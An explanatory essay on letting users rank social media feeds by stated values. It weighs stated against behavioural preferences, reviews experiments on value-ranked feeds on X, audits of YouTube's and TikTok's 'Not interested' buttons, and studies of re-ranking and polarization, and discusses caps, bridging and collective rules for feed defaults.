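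The young adults' study also shows that researchers' methods can widen the gap. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more. Of the 38 people who qualified for this part, 34 engaged with low-quality news even though they had given it at most one coin. A timer and an instruction to act on instinct encourage impulsive choices, while dividing coins encourages careful ones, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

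Flattering answers can't fully explain the gap between what users say and what they do, though. Participants in the Twitter audit openly asked for tweets attacking their opponents, although some may not have thought this unflattering. A feed setting is also private, so users have less reason to try to look good. If they do describe an ideal, they may want help living up to it.

People can also be poor at forecasting what they will want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 news readers had listed with what they clicked. Readers could usually name their main interest but left out much of what they went on to read. The category they clicked most was on their list 77% of the time, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists between readers. But of all the categories that were either on a reader's list or among those they read most, only 23% were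 in both groups, compared with 16% after shuffling.

People's lists of topics are incomplete, which is a good reason to use behaviour to find interests they didn't mention. It is a weaker reason to overrule an explicit request to avoid outrage, because such a request isn't incomplete in the same way. People can also judge posts they have just seen, without having to predict what they will want. Even so, two statements from the same person may differ, as they did when people's questionnaire answers only loosely matched their slider settings.

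The third worry, that settings go stale, applies to behaviour too. People set their preferences once and forget them, so a request from two years ago may no longer reflect what they want. But Trattner gives the example of a person who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. Old signals are a reason for caution whether they come from behaviour or from stated preferences.

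### Rules for updating a stated priority

A system could always follow the user's stated values, even when their behaviour contradicts them. The weight on outrage would stay where the user set it until the user changed it. This protects people from their own impulses and is easy to understand. But if the user worded a request badly, the system would keep hiding the nurse's post however often the user sought out similar posts. People who have changed their minds would also be stuck with an old setting they may have forgotten.

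Trattner defends a version of this rule for explicit instructions. If a user pauses a topic for a month, reading one related article shouldn't end the pause early. Trattner distinguishes training a profile through behaviour from deliberately correcting it, and argues that a correction should last for its stated duration unless the user changes it. Softer requests to "show less" can adapt to behaviour, as long as the platform makes clear what they mean.

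"Less outrage" sounds like one of the softer requests. How much adaptation is acceptable then matters a great deal, as a rule that lets statements decay shows. Let s be the weight the user stated, b the weight the system infers from behaviour, and h the number of days it takes the statement to lose half its influence:

weight after t days = s · 2^(−t/h) + b · (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Suppose the user set outrage to −1, their clicks imply a weight of 0.6, and h is 30 days. The weight is −0.2 after 30 days, reaches zero after about six weeks, and is 0.4 after 90 days. By then the system is promoting outrage to someone who asked for less of it and never withdrew the request. Decay can suit a hobby, as with Facebook's temporary boost for new interests, but it gives the wrong result for weakness of will, because the clicks that replace the request are the ones the user wanted to stop making.

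The system could instead use behaviour only to fill gaps in what the user has asked for. The weight on outrage would stay at −1, and the system would use clicks to set weights for anything the user hadn't mentioned and to choose between posts that fit the request equally well. This approach suits the finding that people's lists are incomplete, but it can be hard to tell what counts as a gap. A user who asked for less outrage may not have thought about football fans shouting at referees, and the system would have to guess whether the request covered them.

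The remaining option is to ask users what they want when their statements and behaviour diverge. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension that does this for YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass can suggest a preference to avoid such clips. It also asks about videos when it can't tell whether they match a preference, and regularly summarises what the person has been watching. It adds and removes videos to keep the feed in line with the answers, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm.

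Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days. Some had the full system, while the others had to update their preferences and start each feed adjustment themselves. People with the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, which probably means one change among seven people. Videos they wanted made up 49% of their feeds and 59% of their viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% in the other group. Both groups rated the system about equally easy to use.

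The study supports the worry about stale settings, since people who weren't prompted hardly ever changed theirs. It doesn't show how much the questions improved the feeds, because Compass also adjusted the feeds automatically, and Barua and colleagues credit those adjustments for much of the difference. Ten days is too short to tell whether people would start dismissing the questions.

Someone asked in the middle of a furious argument may answer on impulse. Asking the next day, with a few of the opened posts as examples, would make a considered answer more likely. The possible answers could match the different explanations for the behaviour: keep the setting, hide only insults, allow such posts this evening, or drop the request. A choice between only "more" and "less" would not show which explanation is right.

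For "less outrage", a combination of these rules seems better than any one of them. The system could use clicks to learn which posts the user counts as outrage, and to weaken the setting a little, but the weight on outrage should never rise above zero without the user's agreement. If the user kept opening outraged posts for several weeks, the platform would ask whether they wanted to change the setting. If they didn't answer, the setting would stay the same, because a platform that profits from clicks shouldn't be able to treat silence as permission.

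## How to test whether a feed follows the stated values

A system can store a user's settings correctly and still show the wrong posts if its scoring or ranking is wrong. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested the finished feed by showing people two unlabelled versions, one ranked by values and one in X's usual order, and asking which was which. They call the share of correct answers recognizability. People who can't tell the feeds apart would score 50% on average by guessing.

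### Recognising a single value

In the first experiment, 141 American X users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their own "For You" feeds, then filled in the 57-item questionnaire. Each person completed four trials, one for each of their top values that appeared in the posts. In each trial, the researchers ranked a fresh pool of up to about 270 posts by that value alone. They showed the participant the top 20 posts beside the top 20 in X's order, named and defined the value, and asked which feed contained more of it.

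Participants picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of the 564 trials. Fifty-two people (36.8%) picked it all four times, compared with about 6% expected by guessing. The team preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. This makes it harder to look at the data first and then choose whichever measure gives the best result.

The results varied widely between values.

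| Value | Trials | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100% | 100–100% |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79.5–97.4% |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% | 81.8–96.4% |
| Achievement | 30 | 86.7% | 73.3–96.7% |
| Self-directed thought | 84 | 72.6% | 63.1–81.0% |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% | 44.4–88.9% |
| Resources | 8 | 62.5% | 25.0–100% |
| Self-directed action | 71 | 62.0% | 50.7–73.2% |
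| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% | 23.5–70.6% |

The perfect score for dominance is weak evidence because it rests on only four answers, and four guesses would all be correct one time in 16. The interval has no width only because the researchers calculated it by resampling those four correct answers. The evidence for caring is much stronger. For stimulation, resources and interpersonal conformity, the intervals include 50%, so participants may have been guessing.

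Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences. One is that some values are harder to explain than others, and most people understand "caring" more easily than "independent actions". The other is that X's feed already contains a lot of stimulation, so ranking by that value changes the feed less.

These results are encouraging for someone who wants more caring in their feed, but the experiment only tested increasing a value. A feed with less achievement might be harder to recognise, because people would have to notice that boasts were missing. The trials are also little evidence that the questionnaire found the right priorities, because the screen named the value and a stranger could have answered most of the questions.

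### Recognising a combination of settings

In the second experiment, also preregistered, 250 people set the sliders themselves, with a randomly assigned limit on how many they could move. They then did four trials with new posts, trying to pick the feed that followed their settings. The researchers later repeated the task with 69 other people, replacing X's order with a random shuffle of the same posts.

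The last column of the table assumes that people either recognised the feed or guessed. Under that assumption, a score of 76.1% means they recognised it in 52% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest.

| Comparison | Correct | Recognised, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, against X's order | 76.1% | 52% |
| Second experiment, against X's order | 63.4% | 27% |
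| – one slider changed | 72.6% | 45% |
| – more than one slider changed | 61.5% | 23% |
| Shuffled posts, one slider available | 71.1% | 42% |
| Shuffled posts, all 19 available | 69.4% | 39% |

The team first tested whether recognition fell steadily as people changed more sliders, and found no statistically significant decline (p = 0.14). They then compared people who had changed one slider with everyone else and found a significant difference (p = 0.02). This second comparison was exploratory. They chose it after noticing the pattern in the results, so its result is more likely to be due to chance than if they had planned the comparison in advance.

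Still, two findings suggest the drop is real. A pilot with 150 people showed a similar drop. The result also barely changed when the team grouped people by their assigned limit, which rules out the explanation that people who chose to move a single slider were better at the task. The size of the drop is much less certain. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that only about 43 people changed a single slider, and that the true drop could be from 1 to 21 percentage points.

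Recognition fell much less with the shuffled posts, from 71.1% to 69.4%, but the two groups had only 32 and 37 people. A larger study could show whether people struggle to recognise combinations of values or whether feeds ranked by them are just harder to tell apart from X's order than from shuffled posts.

Neither comparison rules out the simpler explanation that participants picked whichever feed looked more earnest, since re-ranking tends to bring up posts that express values of any kind. A better test would compare each participant's feed with one ranked by another participant's settings. If participants could pick out their own feed when both expressed values to the same degree, the ranking must have preserved something about their particular priorities.

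### What the feeds contained

To see what was in the feeds of the 47 people who could use all the sliders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used their measure of value strength, which gives posts near the top more weight:

strength = Σ score_i / log₂(i + 1)

Here i is the post's position in the feed. The first post's score counts in full, the second's counts at 63% and the tenth's at 29%. A feed of 20 posts that all scored 6 would have a strength of about 42.

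In X's order, hedonism had an average strength of 8.86 and stimulation 7.13. Values that Schwartz describes as personally focused averaged 4.14, and socially focused values averaged 1.55. On the original 0-to-6 scale, these averages are about 1.3 for hedonism and 0.2 for a typical social value, so even the strongest value was fairly weak in the average post.

The team concludes that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. The figures are consistent with this, but they don't measure what else X could have shown. People may simply post more about having fun than about being dependable.

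Re-ranking by the participants' settings strengthened all four of Schwartz's value groups. Openness to change rose by 3.83, almost as much as self-transcendence, while conservation rose by only 1.31, about the same as self-enhancement.

These increases are probably overstated, because the same GPT-4o scores were used to rank the posts and to measure the result. If GPT-4o wrongly scores a company's boast about its donations as caring, the boast moves up the feed and the measured level of caring rises. Any ranking by imperfect scores favours posts that were scored too highly. Having an independent judge score the ranked feed would avoid this problem.

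For their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues asked readers about the politics and emotions in each tweet, then had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Readers can misjudge the tone of a political opponent, and GPT-4 couldn't see images or links. Both sets of ratings led to similar conclusions, so the weaknesses of either one are less likely to explain the results.

### Does engagement ranking work against users' values?

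To compare the two orders, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs of posts:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 when two feeds have identical orders and −1 when one exactly reverses the other. In the earlier example of four posts, the user's settings gave the order A, B, C, D and predicted engagement gave D, C, B, A, so τ would be −1. In the experiment, the average τ was 0.06, which means that two posts came in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time.

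On their project page, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from this that current algorithms "fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values". The figure shows that the two orders were very different, but a random order would also have an average correlation of about zero with the user's order. Only a clearly negative correlation would show that engagement ranking opposes users' values. Correlations for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

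Even the slight positive correlation may come from the method, because posts with equal totals stay in X's order. If 6% of pairs were ties and the rest were ordered at random, τ would be 0.06.

The comparison also starts only after X has picked the roughly 210 posts in each pool from a far larger number. If X chose them because the user loves gardening, and gardeners often write about caring for nature, the whole pool would suit the user's values even if the order within it had nothing to do with those values.

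Other results from the same experiments also count against the idea that X's order opposes what users want. People with all 19 sliders correctly distinguished their value-ranked feed from X's order 61.0% of the time and from a shuffled feed 69.4% of the time. If X's order opposed their values, it should have been easier to distinguish than the shuffled feed. The difference could be chance, but the team suggests that X's order may contain a little of what users value. Users also strengthened openness to change, the group of values that includes hedonism and stimulation, although X already supplied plenty of both.

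A direct test would be to score every post in the pool with the user's weights, then compare the scores of X's top 20 with those of 20 posts drawn at random. If X's posts scored lower, its ranking would run counter to the user's settings. Epstein and colleagues' comparison of X's "For You" and "Following" feeds is better evidence of a conflict than the rank correlation, because they examined which posts the algorithm added.

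### What recognition leaves out

A feed can be easy to recognise and still be unpleasant to read. If a user asks for more caring and gets 20 charity appeals, they will recognise the feed but may stop using it. A feed with a few more posts from kind friends might suit them much better but be harder to pick out. Users whose usual feed already matches their values could also be unable to tell the two feeds apart.

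Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict long-term use from a single session, or say when people would choose a value-ranked feed over X's. In their think-aloud study, that choice seemed to depend on the account. Several people who used X for work found the sliders less relevant, while others wanted them for personal accounts or for exploring. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* concludes that ranking by stated preferences could make users more satisfied, but its participants never used such a feed day to day.

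A successful translation would have to pass several tests.

| What should be true | How to check |
|---|---|
| The feed reflects this user's settings | The user picks it out from a feed ranked by someone else's settings |
| Each setting changes what its name promises | Researchers move one setting and independent judges rate the posts |
| The user wants the feed | The user tries both feeds and can switch between them freely |
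| The feed keeps following the settings | Researchers measure it again weeks later |
| The user still agrees with the settings | Researchers ask again, using posts the user has seen |

A feed could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might follow a setting perfectly for months after the user stopped wanting that setting.

### Moving one setting

To test a slider, researchers can keep the pool of posts and other settings the same, move the slider one step at a time, and have people rate the top 20 posts at each step. Suppose the average rating for caring goes from 0.8 with the slider at zero to 1.9 at 0.25, and is 2.0 at every higher setting. The slider works, but only its first step has much effect, so a user who moved it from 0.25 to 1 would wrongly think they had made a big change.

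At least one other slider has to be set during this test. If Caring is the only one in use, a weighted sum ranks posts in the same order at every positive setting, because changing the setting multiplies all the totals by the same positive number.

The judges should rate other values too. Giving Caring more weight will probably bring in posts about equality, which many users would welcome, but it might also push out jokes. For a user who wants less status-seeking, the researchers should count the boasts that remain and look at what replaced the ones that were removed.

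Some existing controls would be easy to test this way. According to TechSpot, TikTok's topic sliders have five levels: a default, two for seeing less of a topic and two for seeing more. A tester could take five accounts with the same history and set each to a different level for dance. If the two highest levels produced the same number of dance videos, the slider would offer less choice than it appeared to.

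### Asking again after weeks

Researchers could test whether people want a value-ranked feed by letting them switch easily between it and their usual feed for several weeks. Half the participants should start with the value-ranked feed and half with the usual one, because many people will keep whichever they see first. Researchers could record which feed people use and ask whether they would choose the same settings again.

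The ten-day trial of Compass, the extension for YouTube Shorts, shows why it helps to measure more than once. Barua and colleagues found that feeds in the full system matched people's preferences well from the start and stayed about the same. Feeds in the manual version started much lower but improved by about six percentage points more per session. They never caught up during the trial, but testing only the first session would have exaggerated the difference.

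In the trial, people with the full system saw more than twice the share of videos they wanted and felt significantly more in control. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. With eight people in one group and seven in the other, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Even so, a platform shouldn't assume that people feel better about their time just because the feed contains more of what they asked for.

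People may also stop using a control they like. One participant with the manual version forgot it existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". A study that surveyed only active users would miss such people.

Longer studies could also measure how the platform's algorithm adapts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask whether engaging with value-ranked posts would lead the engagement algorithm to show more of them. If so, the two orders would become more alike, and recognizability could fall because the feed had improved.

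### Audits of platforms' buttons

Outside researchers have mostly tested simpler controls. Ricks and McCrosky's study for Mozilla, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), examined YouTube's feedback buttons. Its 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned people to groups, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each of four groups, and nothing in a fifth.

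The researchers needed the dummy button as a fair baseline because people who reject a video may also start watching other things, which would change their recommendations even if YouTube ignored the button. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with one video a person had rejected and one YouTube later recommended to them, to see whether the two were too similar.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
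|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages, which Mozilla published with the report, apply to pairs that the researchers had picked out as likely to be similar. The researchers also assumed that a similar video was unwanted, but someone who rejected a horror compilation because they had already seen it might have been happy with another. Even with these limitations, 11% is very low for a button labelled "Not interested".

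People gave feedback more often when it was more convenient. Those who could see Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers left out the heaviest users.

More recent research suggests that the problem persists. In the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), marking a post "Not interested" was the most common form of explicit feedback, used by 21 participants. Some found that platforms responded slowly or not very well.

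In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's version of the button with automated accounts. They gave each account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by having it watch videos on the topic. They then copied its viewing history to new accounts by replaying the data that the app had sent to TikTok. Since the copies started with the same history, any consistent differences between them would come from what they did next.

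In an early test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested", about the same as for an account with no history. Using the button reduced the share of cooking videos by 84%, compared with 48% for skipping.

Kaplan and colleagues' accounts pressed TikTok's button on every cooking video they identified, over 200 in all, which few people would do. Mozilla's volunteers chose when to press YouTube's button and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. Because of this difference, the results don't mean that TikTok's button works nearly eight times as well as YouTube's.

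The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts went back to watching the topic while their copies carried on as before. They counted a relapse if an account that had gone back then saw significantly more videos on the topic than its copy.

| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
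|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

According to Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), unwanted topics can return within minutes once users stop pressing the "Not Interested" button. But the accounts that stopped pressing it also started watching the videos again. None of them skipped the videos instead, so the experiment can't show whether a request wears off by itself. It does show that new behaviour can override an earlier request, which is reasonable if the user has changed their mind but harmful if someone trying to quit gambling has a weak moment.

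Kaplan and colleagues point out that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint users, because people who press "Not interested" on a betting video may expect never to see another. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as described is a "dark pattern" (a design that misleads users) and violates the EU's Digital Services Act. He hopes regulators will investigate. TikTok had not replied to the outlet's request for comment.

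The same method could test a request for "more caring". Researchers could copy an account, make the request on one copy only, and have people judge posts from both feeds without knowing which feed each post came from. Each post would need several judges, since readers often disagree about what counts as caring. Automated accounts can't show whether users like the result, so real users would also have to try the slider, with some randomly given one that does nothing. People often feel more in control when they have a slider to move, so the dummy is needed to measure how much of that feeling comes from the feed.

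## How one user's settings affect others, and who should set the limits

A slider can do exactly what its user wants and still affect other people. A feed has only so many places near the top, so when readers move one kind of post up, people who write other kinds of posts lose part of their audience.

Suppose the secretary of a village choir has 1,000 followers and posts about its Christmas service. If 300 of them have lowered the Tradition slider, the post may fall so far down their feeds that they never see it. Without their likes, a system that also ranks by popularity, as Bonsai does, would then place the post lower for people who never touched the slider. The secretary might start writing only the kinds of posts that still reach her followers. A reader who has lowered the societal security slider may also miss a neighbour's posts about a series of burglaries, and so not understand why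 the neighbour wants more police.

DiResta and Kramer point out that ranking affects whose voices get attention, which subjects dominate a conversation and what behaviour gets rewarded. One user's settings hardly change any of this. The effects come from many users making the same choice, or from a default that most people leave alone.

### What re-ranking does to attitudes

A feed can also affect other people by changing how its reader feels about them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024). Affective polarization is dislike between supporters of opposing parties. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

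A browser extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then changed some of the feeds for seven. A language model classified political posts as hostile if they expressed at least four of the eight attitudes Jia and colleagues had used, such as support for partisan violence. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds.

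Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The team equates each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but surveys after the experiment showed no lasting difference in mood. Changing the feeds had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted.

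*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lasted much longer, running for six months around the same election. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, although technical delays made some rankings start later than others. They measured polarization with an index that combined people's feelings about each party with how comfortable they were having friends from the other side.

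| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
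| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political or social issues with ones a language model expected both parties to like | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The overall effect is tiny. The average person with a changed feed would be less polarized than about 51% of the control group. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy across party lines or support for political violence.

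Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Users reported a slightly worse experience, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News reduced hostility towards other people but made the feed a little less pleasant for the user. Anyone who wants to limit users' settings for the sake of others has to justify that kind of trade-off.

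Not every change to a feed has such effects. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tested a chronological feed, a feed without reshared posts and a feed with fewer posts from like-minded sources. They found no effect on polarization from any of these changes. The later experiments may have had an effect because they selected posts by what the posts expressed, as value sliders do.

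Participants in the two later experiments didn't choose their rankings, so the results don't show what happens when people set their own values. Neither experiment measured effects on anyone else's feed. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because less polarized people share less polarizing content and creators would adapt. Their predictions are reasonable, but their experiment couldn't test them. It also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

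### Individual control or common limits

If users don't decide what appears in their feeds, a company usually does. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues review evidence that platforms have removed harmless posts, policed minority groups more heavily and bent or broken their own rules in some high-profile cases. A single set of rules also can't suit everyone. Some users never want to see unreliable claims, while others want to know what their relatives believe so they can talk to them about it. When people have repeated racist insults in order to report them, platforms have sometimes treated their posts as hate speech.

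The choir secretary has a right to speak, but her followers don't have to read her posts, just as they don't have to read a leaflet that comes through the door. Adults can choose their newspapers and friends, so a platform needs a good reason to stop them from choosing which posts they see.

Supporters of limits can reply that people vote on taxes, policing and schools that affect everyone, and that they vote badly if they never hear from the people affected. Someone who throws away a leaflet knows it came, but a user who sets a slider doesn't see which posts it hides. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives this worry some support, because ranking by stated preferences left readers with the fewest tweets from the other political side.

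Personal feeds can also harm the user. In November 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommender breaks EU law because of its "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission believes the feed shows people more and more of what seems to interest them, even when that is mental health problems (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*). TikTok infers those interests from behaviour, so the case is weaker evidence against settings that people choose deliberately. But a depressed user could also ask for sad posts and get nothing else.

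The disagreement depends partly on what happens to a community when its members all set their own values, which no experiment has measured. It also depends on whether the people setting the limits would do better than the users. Until there is evidence of harm, the case for limits is strongest for defaults, because they affect people who never made a choice and anyone can still change them.

### Capping how far a value can move

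Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting users shift a value's prevalence only within some percentile range of the whole population. Suppose a platform counts how many of the top 50 posts in each user's feed express tradition. If 5% of users see fewer than two such posts and 5% see more than 12, the slider could move the number anywhere from two to 12. Someone who wanted no posts expressing tradition would still get two. Limiting prevalence is better than capping the weight itself, because the same weight can have very different effects in different feeds.

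The starting range is a problem, though, if the platform measures it from feeds ranked by engagement, because the cap then preserves what engagement ranking produced. In the X feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied, socially focused values were much weaker than personal ones, so users who wanted more caring might reach the cap quickly. Recalculating the range every year wouldn't help, because once the cap keeps every feed between two and 12, the new range can't be any wider, however much people's wishes have changed.

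A platform could set only a minimum for each value, which would stop users from muting a value completely while letting them ask for as much of it as they liked. But a minimum of two posts for each of Schwartz's 19 values would take up 38 of the feed's 50 places, unless some posts counted towards several values.

A minimum also doesn't determine which posts the system shows to meet it. If the system picks the two posts about tradition by predicted engagement, it may choose the ones most likely to start an argument. The user would then see the most irritating posts about a value they had chosen to see less of, and might like that value even less.

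### Reserving places for bridging posts

Bridging, which promotes content supported by people who previously disagreed, is one way to choose those posts. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reports that X and the discussion platform Polis have used it with varying success. For value-ranked feeds, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose looking for posts that go against the user's values but people broadly appreciate.

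A simple bridging rule scores each post by its approval in the group that likes it less. Suppose an essay insisting that families should eat together every Sunday gets 95% approval from people who raised Tradition and 25% from people who lowered it. A photo of a grandmother teaching the neighbours' children to bake gets 60% and 50% from the same groups. The essay has the higher average, 60% compared with 55%, but the rule ranks the photo higher because its lower figure is 50%, compared with 25% for the essay.

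A platform could reserve three places in every 20 for such posts and let the user's settings order the rest. That is 15% of the feed, the same share that Add News could fill, and the experiment suggests it would slightly reduce hostility and make the experience slightly worse. The evidence for bridging in particular is less encouraging, because neither Diverse Approval nor Uprank Bridging significantly reduced polarization by itself. Uprank Bridging with added penalties for toxic posts did significantly reduce it, but the difference between the two versions was too small to show that the penalties were responsible.

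Bridging also favours what both groups already accept. A campaign for the rights of an unpopular minority may get little approval from the majority, but that doesn't make it wrong or unimportant. Reserving only a few places in the feed for bridging limits the damage, since bridging then can't push such a campaign out of the rest.

The system also has to know which groups to bridge. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues that people divide along different lines in Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi, so the posts that connect them will differ too. A rule designed to bridge Democrats and Republicans would be of little use in a town divided over a new mosque.

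### Turning people's judgments into one rule

Users could set the defaults and limits together. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried a similar approach in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from donors such as shops to organisations such as food pantries. Employees chose who got each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer, but volunteers might have to drive further.

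The team worked with 23 employees, volunteers, donors and recipients over a year. The process had four steps:

1. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how long ago they had last received food.
2. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule.
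3. Participants compared the two versions on new choices and picked the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who reached this step, ten chose the program's estimate and five chose their own rule.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

The Borda count here combines people's rankings, whereas Bonsai uses it to combine a post's relevance, recency and popularity. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. If one voter ranks the options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, b wins with three points, while a gets two and c gets one.

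All but one participant thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The system showed an employee the 12 highest-ranked organisations with an explanation, and the employee made the final choice. In tests on past donations, the system distributed food more fairly than the employees had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also considered the process fair.

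One participant picked his own rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers, while the program's estimate matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. A feed user might similarly prefer their stated values to weights estimated from their choices, however well those weights predict what they do.

The group was small, and all but one participant were white. It included none of the people who eat the food, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

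A feed differs from a food charity in ways that affect almost every step. A donation can go to only one place, so someone has to settle any disagreement about where. Users can each have their own feed, so they need a common rule only for defaults and limits. Travel time and poverty rates are also fairly easy to measure, while readers disagree about which posts are caring. An employee can check each donation, but nobody could check every feed.

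Dividing the votes would also be harder. Participants gave the charity's staff the most votes, nearly half, because the staff knew the whole operation. A social media company also knows its system best, but giving it the same share would favour an organisation that earns money from engagement. Authors and the people discussed in posts would also have a claim to some of the votes.

Deliberation gives people a chance to change their minds before they vote. Sharma, Potter and colleagues, in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, interviewed ten journalists and then involved 114 people in deciding, through individual and collective deliberation, how AI models should handle politically sensitive videos. A panel on feed defaults could hear from the choir secretary and from someone driven off a platform by abuse before voting on a minimum for any value.

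### Why an average may suit nobody

A platform might average everyone's sliders instead of holding a vote. Suppose Ines values caring most, Tom values achievement most and Ruth values tradition most, while all three mildly value pleasure.

| | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tom | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ruth | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
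| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The three strong preferences cancel out, and the average feed ranks posts by pleasure alone. If there are enough photos of cocktails on beaches, they will fill the top of the feed. A photo that scores 6 for pleasure is worth 1.5 to each user, while a post that scores 6 on that user's favourite value would be worth 6.

A Borda count gives the same result. With one post of each kind, the beach photo is everyone's second choice and gets six points, while each of the other posts gets four. Ines, Tom and Ruth don't have to share a feed. If they did, the beach photos would be a sensible compromise, because an equal mix of their favourites would have no net value for any of them.

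Averaging can also ignore a minority completely. If two users set only Tradition, both to 1, and a third sets it to −1, the average is about 0.33. Any positive weight on a single value produces the same order, so the third user gets the reverse of what they asked for. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the fairness of this kind of averaging in a proposal to combine people's answers to moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Cars on the same road may need a common rule, but a feed could offer new users several defaults, each based on a group with similar settings, and let them choose.

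### The same tools in other hands

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that platforms or governments could use value ranking to force values on a population. A government might press a platform to give more weight to Lawfulness and Societal security, and less to Independent thoughts, in every feed. The platform would only need to set three new weights in its existing formula.

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X shows how hard this could be to notice. The extension cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% without deleting any of them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. But most readers won't see a post that is far enough down the feed, and its author has no deletion to appeal. About 74% of participants, including some whose feeds had become more hostile, said they hadn't noticed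 any effect on their experience of X.

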